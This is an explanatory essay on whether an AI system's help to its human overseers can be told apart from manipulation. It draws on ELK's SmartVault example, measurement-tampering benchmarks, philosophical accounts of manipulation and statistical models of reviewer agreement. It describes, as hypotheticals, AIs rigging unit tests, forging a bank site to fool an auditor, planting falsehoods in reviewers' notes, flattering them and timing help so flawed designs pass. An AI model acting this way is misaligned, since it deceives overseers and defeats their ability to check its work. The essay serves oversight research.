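# Can improving human overseers be told apart from manipulating them?

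## Why might helping human overseers look like tampering?

People who build or use AI systems often cannot check directly whether a system did what they wanted. They rely instead on reports from people and instruments, such as an engineer's review of the code, a doctor's assessment of the diagnosis, or camera footage of the warehouse. Judging or training a system this way is called oversight-based evaluation. An observer, or overseer, is a person whose judgement is used in the evaluation.

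An AI system can affect its overseers as well as its work. It may help them judge more accurately, or it may manipulate them, which roughly means shifting their judgement by illegitimate means, though philosophers disagree about which means are illegitimate. Both change what overseers report about the system, sometimes in the same direction. Those reports are often the only evidence anyone has about the system, and it is an open question whether anyone can reliably tell improvement from manipulation.

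Suppose three reviewers judge an AI system's engineering designs, half of which are sound and half flawed. After they have worked as usual for some months, the AI system fixes their sleep schedule, removes interruptions from their day, and gives them shared notes on every design. They then pass some designs of a kind they used to reject, reject some of a kind they used to pass, and agree with one another more often.

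An outsider who sees only the verdicts can tell that something has changed, but not what. The reviewers may have become better judges, or they may all be repeating the same mistake from the notes, or a falsehood that the AI system planted there. Or the designs themselves may have become easier to judge.

### Why agreement counts as evidence

More agreement would normally be good news. If three people examine a design separately and all report the same crack, the simplest explanation is that the crack is real. The crack is then a common cause, a single fact that makes several observers report the same thing.

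How strongly the reviewers' agreement supports a design depends on how their errors are related. Suppose each reviewer is right about 80 per cent of designs, whether sound or flawed, and their errors are conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether a design is sound, learning that one reviewer erred doesn't help us predict whether another did. All three then pass a sound design with probability 0.8³, about 51 per cent, and a flawed one with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, so a unanimous pass is 64 times as likely for a sound design as for a flawed one. If two of the reviewers instead copy the third, each is still right 80 per cent of the time, but a unanimous pass is only four times as likely for a sound design as for a flawed one, the same as a pass from one reviewer alone.

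### The diamond in the vault

The closest published work, from the Alignment Research Center, concerns sensors more than people. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that holds a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the vault's many actuators, so an AI controls them. Part of that AI is a predictor, which takes in the camera's footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage the model rates highest.

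Then a robber comes. One plan keeps the diamond on its pedestal. Another lets the robber take it and either leaves a fake or feeds the camera a picture of the diamond. The actions are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people rate the footage, which looks the same either way. Both plans get the same rating, and nothing in the search favours the one that saves the diamond.

In some sense the predictor "knows" about the fake, since it could hardly have predicted the footage otherwise. Getting an AI to report what it knows but observers cannot see is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. An obvious approach is to attach a "reporter" to the predictor and train it on questions simple enough that people are sure of the answers. But two very different reporters do equally well in that training. The direct translator translates what the predictor has worked out about the diamond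 into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and answers with that. The two give the same answers whenever people understand what happened, but when the footage would fool a person, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Human error makes this worse. If the people who label the training data ever make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores better than the honest reporter, which is one reason to want well-rested reviewers.

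More cameras or more attentive evaluators might help. Christiano and colleagues think redundancy is sensible but do not want to rely on it, partly because sophisticated plans may defeat it and partly because they dislike a world where people must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI. In a footnote, they count people among the sensors. Somebody could visit the vault and report what they found, but in the worst case the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the "report" itself. A person and a camera both turn a state of the world into a report, and an AI can interfere with either. An appendix lists some ways a scene of happy people could mislead: the camera may be pointing at a moving picture, the people may be actors trained to look happy, or they may be the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

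*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies the general problem of measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes several sensors or observers report a good result that did not happen. A small example is a coding model that rigs its unit tests to pass instead of writing a program that works. The paper divides cases where every measurement looks good into real positives, where the result is good, and fake positives, where it is not.

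One of Roger and colleagues' four datasets has an auditor as the observer. The language model GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI with a profit target and a deadline, then predicted what the auditor would find by consulting the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions. In some stories the AI earns the money, while in one it plans to forge the bank's website and send the auditor a phishing email so that the forgery passes for the real site. About 16 per cent of the training stories are real positives and 13 per cent are fake positives. Roger and colleagues deliberately made the task harder by including stories in which the AI pursues its profit by hacking, identity theft or forgery. Those plans sound like tampering, but the money may really be in the account. So even in this fairly clean setting, a suspicious-looking action is a poor guide to whether the auditor's findings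 are false.

### One pattern, two causes

Consistency among the reports doesn't show whether they are honest either. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* treats matching views of a diamond from several angles as a sign that the cameras are detecting a real diamond, but skilled tampering would also make the views match. The center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains that readings can be coherent because they reflect a coherent world or because somebody designed a coherent fiction.

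The ELK report illustrates this with miasma, the bad air that doctors once blamed for disease. In the example, an AI attributes flu to viruses, while its overseers attribute it to miasma. Ten guests fall ill after a party. If miasma is the only thing in the overseers' picture of the world that makes ten people ill together, Christiano and colleagues think the AI should tell them that miasma was present. Something real did produce the pattern, and "miasma" is the overseers' word for it. If a bioterrorist instead looks up the guest list and poisons the same ten people, the overseers see the same pattern and may blame miasma again. This time they are wrong, because the poisoner reproduced the correlation without its usual cause.

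They use the case to illustrate what an honest AI should answer, and they admit that its boundaries are fuzzy because the idea of miasma is so vague. Although they don't apply the case to the three reviewers, it carries over fairly naturally. When three verdicts move together, the design is usually the cause, but it is also possible that someone did something to each reviewer in turn.

The reviewers are a harder case than the party. Evidence that someone acted on every guest would count heavily against the miasma theory, because nobody poisons guests for their own good. The AI system did act on all three reviewers, but what it did may have been good for them, so evidence of its actions counts much less against the theory that the reviewers improved. A rule that treats any such interference as tampering would therefore flag some harmless or helpful actions. The vault example has a similar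 problem. Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a model's output arises for the same internal reasons as in trusted cases, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it may flag a clever new defence of the diamond as readily as a doctored camera.

### What the AI system changed

Sleep, quiet and shared notes do different things to the reviewers' errors, and it helps to separate capacity, information and communication.

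Reviewers who are healthier and more focused make fewer errors. If their errors were independent before, they can stay independent, and the three reviewers agree more often because each is right more often. Agreement can also fall. If the reviewers used to be exhausted on the same evenings and approved every design, exhaustion was a common cause of their errors. Once it is gone, they may disagree about designs they all used to approve.

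Better information, such as the result of an accurate new stress test, makes reviewers more accurate. But if they all receive the same result, they also share any errors in it, so their accuracy and their shared errors can both increase. Giving each reviewer a separate test would avoid some of these shared errors.

More communication helps when the reviewer who spotted the crack tells the other two, but it also lets a confident reviewer persuade the others that a real crack isn't there. Either way, the panel no longer gives three independent readings. In discussing checks on an AI's answers, Christiano and colleagues mention a related result from complexity theory, in which a weak verifier questions powerful "provers". A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say. Two provers who cannot talk to each other, like suspects questioned in separate rooms, have to keep their stories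 consistent without knowing what the other has heard. This makes honesty the best strategy for a much broader class of problems.

The shared notes combine information with communication, and the party under review wrote them.

These changes are easy to confuse because they can raise agreement by the same amount. The reviewers described earlier are each right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors that are equally likely in either direction, so they are unanimous on 52 per cent of designs. If they were unanimous on 73 per cent after the AI system's changes, any of the last four rows below would produce that figure.

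| What happened | Verdicts are unanimous | A given reviewer is right | A unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 52% | 80% | 98% |
| Rest makes each reviewer 90% accurate, with errors still independent | 73% | 90% | 99.9% |
| On 7 designs in 16, all three follow one colleague | 73% | 80% | 87% |
| On 7 designs in 16, all three follow notes that are right half the time | 73% | 67% | 69% |
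| On 7 designs in 16, all three follow notes that are always wrong | 73% | 45% | 39% |

The four cases match in more than their rate of unanimity. In all four, each reviewer is the lone dissenter on 9 per cent of designs, and any given combination of passes and rejections is equally common. So an outsider who saw only the verdicts, however many, could not tell reviewers who are right 90 per cent of the time from reviewers who do worse than chance. The match is exact only because the example is so tidy. A fourth reviewer, or a known and uneven mix of sound and flawed designs, would help to tell the cases apart.

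### Wanting help and needing independence

Forbidding AI systems to influence their overseers at all would rule out a lot of useful help. The ELK report considers a strategy in which AI assistants help people learn new things and test new hypotheses, so that they can label cases they previously could not. Christiano and colleagues recommend pushing such techniques as far as possible in practice. They assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, but worry that training may give an AI knowledge that people, even with that help, could acquire only with far more computation, so that overseers would need more help than they are likely to get.

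Human oversight is a weaker check on an AI once that AI has shaped its overseers. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* points out that people working with AI can perform as well as or better than they would alone, while working with it introduces hidden weaknesses. Both the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act call for human oversight, but neither examines how AI shapes overseers' decisions.

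*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) discusses scientists who try to influence AI reviewers, and it separates changes that improve the paper from changes that target how the evaluator responds. This rule works well for hidden instructions in a manuscript. But in the office, it makes the sleep schedule look like tampering, because the schedule does nothing to improve the designs and affects only the people who judge them.

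Kim (2026), in *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, describes a similar problem in psychology. An AI system infers that someone is anxious and talks to them accordingly, and the person later describes themselves in a way that fits the inference better. The system may have been right, or it may have changed the person or the way they describe themselves. Kim also imagines a system that correctly predicts social withdrawal and then helps to prevent it, so that the prediction looks wrong. If the system instead steers the person away from unfamiliar activities, the prediction looks right. Good help can therefore lower the agreement between a prediction and the person it describes, while harm can raise it. This is different from agreement among reviewers, but in both cases the AI system has helped produce the evidence about itself.

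An appendix to the ELK report about "humans going crazy off distribution" is perhaps the closest earlier statement of the question. It comes after a proposal for detecting manipulation too subtle for the victim to notice. Suppose a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch, and five years later that person decides to devote their time to making paperclips. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing many possible versions of the person, who each saw a different advertisement. If nearly all of them see little value in paperclips, the decision to make them is suspect.

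They then describe a case where this comparison fails. Suppose people need a particular mixture of air to think clearly, and most other mixtures derange them too slowly for observers to notice. Sane people are then the exception across all possible atmospheres, so the comparison treats the deranged people as normal. The procedure cannot distinguish a rare condition that human reasoning depends on from an adversary's interference. Sleep could be another such condition. If most ways of running the office leave the reviewers tired, three rested reviewers look like the anomaly.

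Their tentative answer is to favour the conditions most like those to which people are adapted. That would support giving overseers a night's sleep much more clearly than giving them notes written by the AI system under review. They do not trust default conditions in the same way, since other manipulators may already have influenced them.

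## When does influencing a person's judgement count as manipulation?

Naturalness doesn't settle whether an influence is manipulation, even though sleep may be more natural for people than reading an AI system's notes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation, which works without the person's full awareness or understanding, with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two. The reviewers' sleep schedule fits neither description, since they know all about it and nobody used arguments to change their beliefs.

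In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle reviews philosophers' attempts to define manipulation. Most definitions treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

### Bypassing reason

Suppose a message flashed on a screen too briefly to notice could make people buy a drink. The buyers would have no chance to weigh it up, and nearly everyone would call it manipulation. Real subliminal advertising is probably much weaker, but the imaginary version shows the appeal of the idea that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. That idea explains both how manipulation differs from rational persuasion and why people resent it.

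Taken literally, though, the definition leaves out most everyday manipulation, such as guilt trips, whose victims are thinking the whole time. Some philosophers therefore require only that the influence be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. AI researchers often describe it similarly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, characterises manipulation as often covert and as a way of getting round deliberate scrutiny. But manipulation can also be open. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the aim. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. The smell may sway even buyers who know exactly what the agent is doing.

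Another way to loosen the definition is to count any non-rational influence, but that is too broad. Graphic pictures of what smoking does may give a smoker no new information, yet they aren't obviously manipulative. Neither is dressing up for an interview, although a good suit is poor evidence of what someone is usually like. Klenk adds that people often accept a credible source's word without consciously reasoning about it. If that were manipulation, a laboratory would be manipulating reviewers whenever they took its measurements on trust.

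### Trickery and pressure

On the trickery view, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an unwarranted emotion. Iago does this to Othello, and the forged bank website does it to the auditor. Noggle has argued that attention can also be faulty, when too much of it goes to something that matters less for the decision. If the AI system's notes dwell on a design's elegant hinge while the crack is in the frame, they could trick the reviewers without containing a false sentence.

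Defenders of this view disagree about who decides what is faulty. Some count only what the influencer regards as a false belief or a bad reason, while others use an objective standard. This matters for overseers because an AI system might give reviewers a wrong stress test that it "believes" to be right. By the influencer's standard that isn't manipulation, even though the reviewers end up as wrong as they would if the system had manipulated them.

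Nagging and emotional blackmail can work without trickery. Someone who gives in because a friend threatens to sulk may understand the situation perfectly. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The doctor has neither convinced the patient nor made refusal impossible. Faden, Beauchamp and King place manipulation in this middle ground between persuasion and coercion. An AI system could do something similar by answering every rejection with ten pages of objections, until the reviewers find it easier to approve.

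Manipulation can't be defined as pressure alone either, since a con artist may apply none. Noggle points out that most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Manipulation could be defined as either trickery or pressure, but this wouldn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle suggests that both work through mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any sharp boundary exists.

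Anne Barnhill thinks that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than finding the feature that makes people suspicious and asking whether it is a problem. This approach seems sensible for overseers because the main worry about them is fairly specific: that their verdicts will stop depending on whether the AI system did good work.

### Why sleep and quiet are hard cases

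The sleep schedule strengthens the reviewers' ability to reason, which the simple "bypasses reason" test is supposed to protect. Yet the test classifies the schedule as manipulation, because sleep changes how the reviewers' brains work without giving them reasons, and they can't examine and reject that change as they could an argument.

Several newer accounts avoid this result by considering how the influence affects reasoning. Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, intentionally uses non-rational means that make deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo describes it as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. Under either account, making sure reviewers get a good night's sleep isn't manipulation, but keeping them at their desks until they're too tired to argue is.

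However, Noggle notes that there are many notions of what counts as a reason, and these accounts need to specify which ones matter. This is a practical problem in Quiet. When the AI system removes interruptions, the reviewers can think harder about whatever is in front of them, but one of those interruptions might have been a colleague phoning about a crack. So whoever decides what counts as an interruption also decides, to some extent, which reasons the reviewers can respond to.

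A similar question arises in the debate about nudges, which are subtle, non-coercive influences on how people decide, meant to lead them to better choices. A surgeon might say that an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate instead of a 10 per cent fatality rate, because some evidence suggests that more patients then agree to it. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to describe the odds somehow. Noggle answers that passengers on a crowded subway car are bound to bump into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview. Similarly, the reviewers have to read the designs in some order, but that doesn't entitle the AI system to choose whichever order gets its designs approved.

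The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrast nudges with boosts, which build people's competence to decide for themselves. One boost would be teaching patients to restate percentages as numbers of people so that they can see through the surgeon's framing. Boosts need the person's cooperation, and their effects should last after the teaching stops. Tutoring the reviewers to read stress tests fits this description well. Sleep doesn't fit either category very well. It doesn't steer the reviewers towards a particular verdict, but it also teaches them nothing, and its benefit is lost after a few bad nights.

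Ethicists who write about human enhancement make a related distinction between indirect means, such as education, which work through a person's own thinking, and direct means, such as drugs, which act on the brain. Sleep seems closer to a direct means. Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer argue that the distinction matters morally only to the extent that it reflects whether the person takes an active part. Active participation seems closer to what people care about. Giving reviewers a schedule they asked for is quite different from secretly giving them a sedative, even if both produce eight hours of sleep.

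### Does an AI system have to mean it?

Many definitions of manipulation require intent, and it's controversial whether AI systems have any. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, consider systems that might manipulate people even if no designer wanted them to. They describe manipulation along four axes (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and find difficulties with each.

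A system has an incentive to change people when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues identify such incentives with causal influence diagrams, which map a system's decisions, the things those decisions affect, and its reward. If a path runs from the system's actions through a person's beliefs to its reward, the system has an incentive to control those beliefs. An AI system scored on its reviewers' verdicts has such a path through the reviewers' state of mind. The path exists whether the system helps the reviewers sleep or flatters them, so the incentive alone doesn't distinguish improving reviewers from manipulating them. A system may also fail to act on an incentive, or manipulate someone by chance without having one.

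Intent, in their sense, means that a system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. One could check for it by changing how the system's actions affect people and seeing whether the system adapts to keep its influence, but there is no agreed way to measure intent. If the definition leaves intent out, a harmful action that a system tries once, while exploring at random, may count as manipulation.

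Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it's likely to be necessary for manipulation, because people who know about the influence have been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. The example of the nagging teenager suggests this division is too simple. It's also unclear what people must be unaware of, since they might know that a system is operating but not how it was trained or how it chooses what to show them.

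To judge whether an influence is harmful, we have to compare its effect with what would otherwise have happened. If we compare people with how they were before, all learning looks harmful. Carroll and colleagues mention a system that chooses the order of maths exercises. It is designed to have an incentive to change students' beliefs, and it would be useless if it didn't. We could instead estimate how people would have changed without the system, but someone still has to decide what "without the system" means and whether the difference is bad. For the three reviewers, the baseline without the system might include chronic exhaustion.

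Other proposals define manipulation without requiring intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that foreseeable harm could replace intent, as it does in the law of negligence. Klenk proposes that influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective and its means weren't chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. His example is a website owner whose software tests several page designs and automatically keeps the most effective one. That design may make it exhausting to cancel a subscription, although the owner never intended to trap anybody.

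Suppose the AI system tried a hundred office arrangements and kept the one that produced the most approvals. It might settle on a schedule that lets reviewers sleep better, or on dim lighting that hides cracks. On Klenk's view, both choices look manipulative, because the system was indifferent to whether the reviewers could see the reasons for and against a design. That seems right as a warning about the system, but it's less convincing to call the better sleep manipulative, since it may have improved the reviewers anyway. Klenk himself worries that his criterion might make all generative AI count as manipulative.

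Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines both terms by their effects alone. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move someone's beliefs further from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it does the same to their choices. Under semi-ideal conditions, the person has been shown all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think. These definitions need no theory of what goes on inside the AI system, and an experimenter could at least approximate the conditions.

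None of these accounts gives overseers practical guidance for their daily work. Three simpler tests come up repeatedly in this literature, and each catches something the others miss.

### Would the person endorse it afterwards?

The most obvious test is to ask users whether they approve of a change once it has occurred, as Carroll and colleagues suggest. This has the advantage of relying on what users themselves want, and the results are reasonable in many ordinary cases. For example, people are usually glad they learned maths and annoyed to discover that a company kept them subscribed by hiding the cancel button.

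People's endorsement of an influence becomes unreliable when the influence has changed the judgement they use to endorse it. Suppose the AI system praises the reviewers until they regard it as an unusually perceptive colleague. If someone asks whether they approve of how it has treated them, they'll sincerely say yes, because the praise has also affected their opinion of the praise. Klenk imagines an extreme version, in which an AI system changes users' views about what counts as manipulation, so that they judge covert influence and induced mistakes to be legitimate persuasion. He thinks designers shouldn't simply revise their theory of manipulation to match those views.

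Using people's approval to judge whether an influence was manipulative is circular, even when the influence was good. If a sleep schedule leaves reviewers better rested and they approve of it, they are using judgement that the schedule improved. Their approval may well be correct, but it's weak evidence that the influence was good. If 95 per cent of people who were helped would approve, and so would 95 per cent of people who were successfully manipulated, approval doesn't favour either explanation.

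Tarsney's version is better because people must see the relevant information before they endorse anything, so it can expose a misleading brochure. But he chooses not to assume that people in semi-ideal conditions deliberate well, since deciding what counts as good deliberation would bring back the controversial judgements he wants to avoid. If an AI system has taught the reviewers to dismiss metallurgists, giving them every metallurgy report and a month to read them may not help. Tarsney also estimates that testing even one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work.

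Asking for a person's consent beforehand avoids the circularity. A student can request help with maths, and a reviewer can agree to a sleep schedule before it starts. But people may judge less well before the influence than after it. An exhausted reviewer may insist that four hours of sleep is plenty, and someone who can't read a stress test is badly placed to choose a tutor. Another option is to ask people whom the AI system hasn't influenced, but that has problems too.

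Reviewers' objections are probably more informative than their approval, because a successful manipulator would have tried to prevent objections. If reviewers are furious when they learn what the AI system did, that is some evidence of manipulation, though not conclusive, since plenty of students resent a good teacher.

### Could the influence be disclosed without losing its effect?

Some ways of improving a person's judgement work just as well when the person knows their purpose. Sleep is one, and a good argument is another, even if the speaker adds, "I am telling you this to change your mind." Many tricks lose most of their effect once they are disclosed. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop another person boarding a plane by mentioning some recent crashes, all of them real. The effect would be much smaller if the speaker added that they had picked the crashes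 for that purpose and left out the millions of safe flights.

The disclosure test has an advantage over endorsement, because someone can in principle apply it before the influence takes effect. It also suggests a remedy, disclosing the influence and seeing how much of its effect remains. But the remaining effect may still be manipulation. Buyers can know about the cookies, and people who struggle to cancel a subscription usually know that they're struggling. Tarsney makes the same point about advertisements and political messages. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that treating exposure as the cure for manipulation leaves the victims to spot it.

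Some legitimate influence would also fail the test. A manager might slip a few designs with known flaws into the reviewers' pile to keep them alert, and labelling those designs would ruin the exercise. Announcing the practice without identifying the designs seems enough to make it fair, so the test depends on how much has to be disclosed. An AI system might have to disclose its aim, its method, or the whole process that led it to choose that method.

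The test also has a problem if the AI system supplies the explanation, because it then relies on the system's honesty, which it was meant to check. The human simulator from the vault example would give whatever explanation the reviewers found believable.

### Does it make judgement more sensitive to the facts?

The third test comes closest to what oversight needs. A simple measure of the reviewers' sensitivity is the gap between the percentage of sound designs they pass and the percentage of flawed ones they pass. Better rest widened this gap from 60 percentage points (80% of sound designs and 20% of flawed ones) to 80 (90% and 10%).

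Reviewers can be right more often while becoming less sensitive to whether a design is sound. Suppose the AI system starts showing them only its favourable test results, and they now pass 99 per cent of sound designs and 90 per cent of flawed ones. If 95 per cent of designs are sound, the reviewers' accuracy rises from 80 to about 95 per cent, but the gap between the two pass rates has fallen to 9 points. They are right more often because they approve nearly everything and most designs are sound, so they would be little use if the AI system's work got worse.

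This test handles sleep and quiet because it doesn't depend on whether the influence gave anyone reasons. It also handles flattery, which might raise the pass rate for sound designs but would raise it for flawed ones too. Its main practical drawback is that someone has to establish independently which designs are sound.

A deeper objection is that an influence could pass the test and still be manipulation. Tarsney describes a system that conceals evidence about vaccine side effects so that people will hold the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. He doesn't want AI systems to do this, because developers would then be deciding what people should believe. An AI system might likewise invent a story about a collapsed bridge to make reviewers look harder for cracks. The reviewers' verdicts would then track the facts better even though the system had lied to them.

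Whether an influence is manipulative is a separate question from whether it damages the evidence. Honest notes that contain a mistake can make reviewers less accurate, but they don't manipulate anyone. The invented bridge is manipulative even though it can make reviewers more accurate. It should still worry someone who cares only about good designs, because the reviewers' accuracy now depends on the AI system continuing to tell useful lies, and they cannot tell when the lies stop being useful.

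The test also has to specify which facts it covers. A tutor could make the reviewers excellent at finding cracks but leave them very bad at noticing that the AI system had altered the test rig. A test that covered only cracks would show this as pure improvement.

### Changing the work or changing the evaluator

Scientific publishing has a similar problem. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* defines manipulation of AI-mediated review as shifting an outcome without a matching improvement in the scientific evidence. The survey counts both hidden instructions and "presentation optimization" as manipulation. The second is less clearly manipulation, because a better-written paper may be easier to judge correctly. The survey acknowledges that a change in score while the science stays fixed shows that the evaluator is sensitive to something, but doesn't by itself distinguish clearer presentation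 from manipulation.

It therefore helps to separate the quality of work from its assessability, meaning how easily an evaluator can tell good work from bad. Suppose the AI system adds clear, labelled diagrams to every design and changes nothing else. If the reviewers then pass more of the sound designs and fewer of the flawed ones, the diagrams made the designs easier to assess, but if they pass more of both, the diagrams probably just impressed them. This applies the fact-sensitivity test to a change in the work's presentation.

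The same reasoning rescues the sleep schedule. An influence that targets the evaluator deserves more scrutiny, but it isn't manipulation for that reason alone.

### What AI developers tell their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a long statement of the values it wants them to have, which Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls a crucial part of that training. That statement, Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, defines manipulation as influencing someone "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". It allows Claude to share evidence, give demonstrations and sound arguments, and appeal to emotions or self-interest where this is accurate and relevant. A separate rule forbids deceiving people through selective emphasis or technically true statements. The document also requires Claude to use only legitimate means to influence the people who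 oversee it.

The definition is a version of "bypassing reason", but the practical advice is closer to the disclosure test. It's a red flag if Claude wouldn't feel comfortable sharing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset to find out. Sleep isn't among the examples of legitimate influence, but it easily passes this test. Askell and Carlsmith also want AI to help people be "smarter and saner", and want people's trust in AI to depend on whether the AI deserves it. Both aims resemble fact-sensitivity.

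The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, puts more weight on the purpose of the influence. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes commitments to optimise answers for the user's benefit instead of revenue, and never to intentionally compromise objectivity through hidden system instructions in products such as ChatGPT. In a post about an earlier version, OpenAI encouraged thoughtful answers to sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". Objectivity depends partly on the facts, but otherwise these rules concern aims, which an overseer can't observe. The first version, from 2024, went further, with the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Taken literally, that would discourage an AI system from telling a reviewer about a crack.

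Google DeepMind's researchers have combined several criteria for manipulation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by the company, is concerned with assistants that subvert people's rational deliberation in a non-transparent way, where the likely outcome favours the AI, its designers or a third party. One example is a fitness assistant that is trained to keep users engaged and withholds the risks of excessive exercise. The report treats covertness as common in manipulation but not required. An earlier DeepMind definition, by Kenton and colleagues in 2021, combines all three philosophical accounts. It requires that the person's response benefit the AI and come from bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure. Tarsney objects that an AI system trustworthy enough for people to believe without deliberating might meet the condition of bypassed deliberation.

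The benefit requirement is hard to apply to influence on overseers. An AI system benefits from more accurate reviewers if its work is good and from less accurate ones if its work is bad. So knowing that the system gained from a change in its reviewers doesn't help much in telling improvement from manipulation unless someone already knows how good its work was.

### Six cases

The answers below are judgements about typical cases, and details could change most of them.

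| Influence on the reviewers | Would they endorse it afterwards? | Does it still work once disclosed? | Are verdicts more sensitive to the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Probably | Yes | Usually |
| Fewer interruptions | Probably, unless they learn that something important was blocked | Yes | Yes, if the interruptions carried no evidence |
| Shared notes | Probably, if they trust the notes | Yes, if they can check the notes | Depends on the notes, and any errors are shared |
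| Tutoring | Probably, though some may resent it | Yes | Yes for what it covers, with possible blind spots elsewhere |
| True but selective evidence | Often, until they see what was left out | Much less | Usually not |
| Flattery | Often | Usually less, though people can enjoy praise they see through | No |

The table assumes that the AI system applies each influence evenly, but it might not. Suppose the system arranges a good night's sleep before the reviewers judge designs that look worse than they are, and lets them stay up late before they judge designs with hidden flaws. Every night of sleep it provides would pass all three tests, but the system would still be manipulating the reviewers by choosing when to provide it. They could notice this only by comparing the nights it helped with the nights it didn't.

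## Can agreement among observers show whether they were improved or misled?

To test whether verdicts track the facts, someone has to know which designs are sound, and often nobody does. It would help if the verdicts alone showed whether the AI system had improved the reviewers or misled them. In the opening example, three reviewers' verdicts couldn't show this, though a fourth reviewer seemed likely to help. A simpler model makes it clearer when extra reviewers help.

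### Two teams with identical verdicts

Suppose that half of the designs are sound, and that each of three reviewers is right about any design with probability *a*, with conditionally independent errors. Two reviewers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If *a* is 0.7, two reviewers agree on 58 per cent of designs. If the AI system then helps the reviewers sleep and concentrate until *a* is 0.9, two members of this improved team agree on 82 per cent.

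The misled team also starts at 0.7, but the AI system attaches a note to each of its designs, recommending a pass or a rejection according to a coin toss. Each reviewer independently follows the note 90 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Two reviewers agree if both follow the note or both go against it, which happens on 82 per cent of designs (0.9² + 0.1²). But the notes are unrelated to the designs, so each reviewer is right only half the time.

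The two teams' verdicts also match in every other detail. In both teams, the three reviewers unanimously pass 36.5 per cent of designs and unanimously reject another 36.5 per cent. Each of the six mixed patterns, such as pass, pass, reject, occurs for 4.5 per cent of designs.

As in the opening example, the pattern of verdicts doesn't show how good the notes are. These reviewers would produce the same pattern whether the notes were always right or always wrong, but they would be 90 per cent accurate in the first case and 10 per cent accurate in the second.

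Adding reviewers doesn't help to tell the two teams apart. With *n* reviewers, both teams are unanimous on a proportion 0.9ⁿ + 0.1ⁿ of designs, and every other pattern of agreement is also equally common in both. The misled reviewers' verdicts share the note as their common cause instead of the truth, so each new reviewer adds another noisy reading of the note. The majority of nine misled reviewers would match the note on 99.9 per cent of designs but be right about only half of them.

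### What a fourth reviewer can reveal

Extra reviewers are more useful when the influence comes and goes. Suppose that on 4 designs in 7, chosen at random, all the reviewers copy the coin-toss note, and on the rest they ignore it and judge independently, each with a 0.7 chance of being right. Each reviewer on this partly misled team is then right 58.6 per cent of the time.

With three reviewers, its verdicts are again identical to the improved team's. This is because three people who can only pass or reject a design either all agree, which makes three agreeing pairs, or split two to one, which makes one. How often pairs agree therefore determines how often the whole team does, whatever the cause. Four people can also split two to two, so the same rate of agreement between pairs can come from different mixtures of unanimous, three-to-one and two-to-two votes.

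| What happened | A given reviewer is right | Three reviewers are unanimous | Four are unanimous | Four split 3–1 | Four split 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved: independent errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 73% | 65.6% | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| Misled: 90% follow an unrelated note | 50% | 73% | 65.6% | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| Partly misled: all copy the note on 4 designs in 7 | 58.6% | 73% | 67.8% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
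| Clearer designs: 4 in 7 become obvious to everyone | 87.1% | 73% | 67.8% | 20.9% | 11.3% |

The easiest difference to spot is in the number of even splits. In 200 designs, we would expect about 10 even splits from the improved team and 23 from the partly misled one. The gap in unanimity is much smaller, and it would take roughly 2,000 designs to distinguish it from chance.

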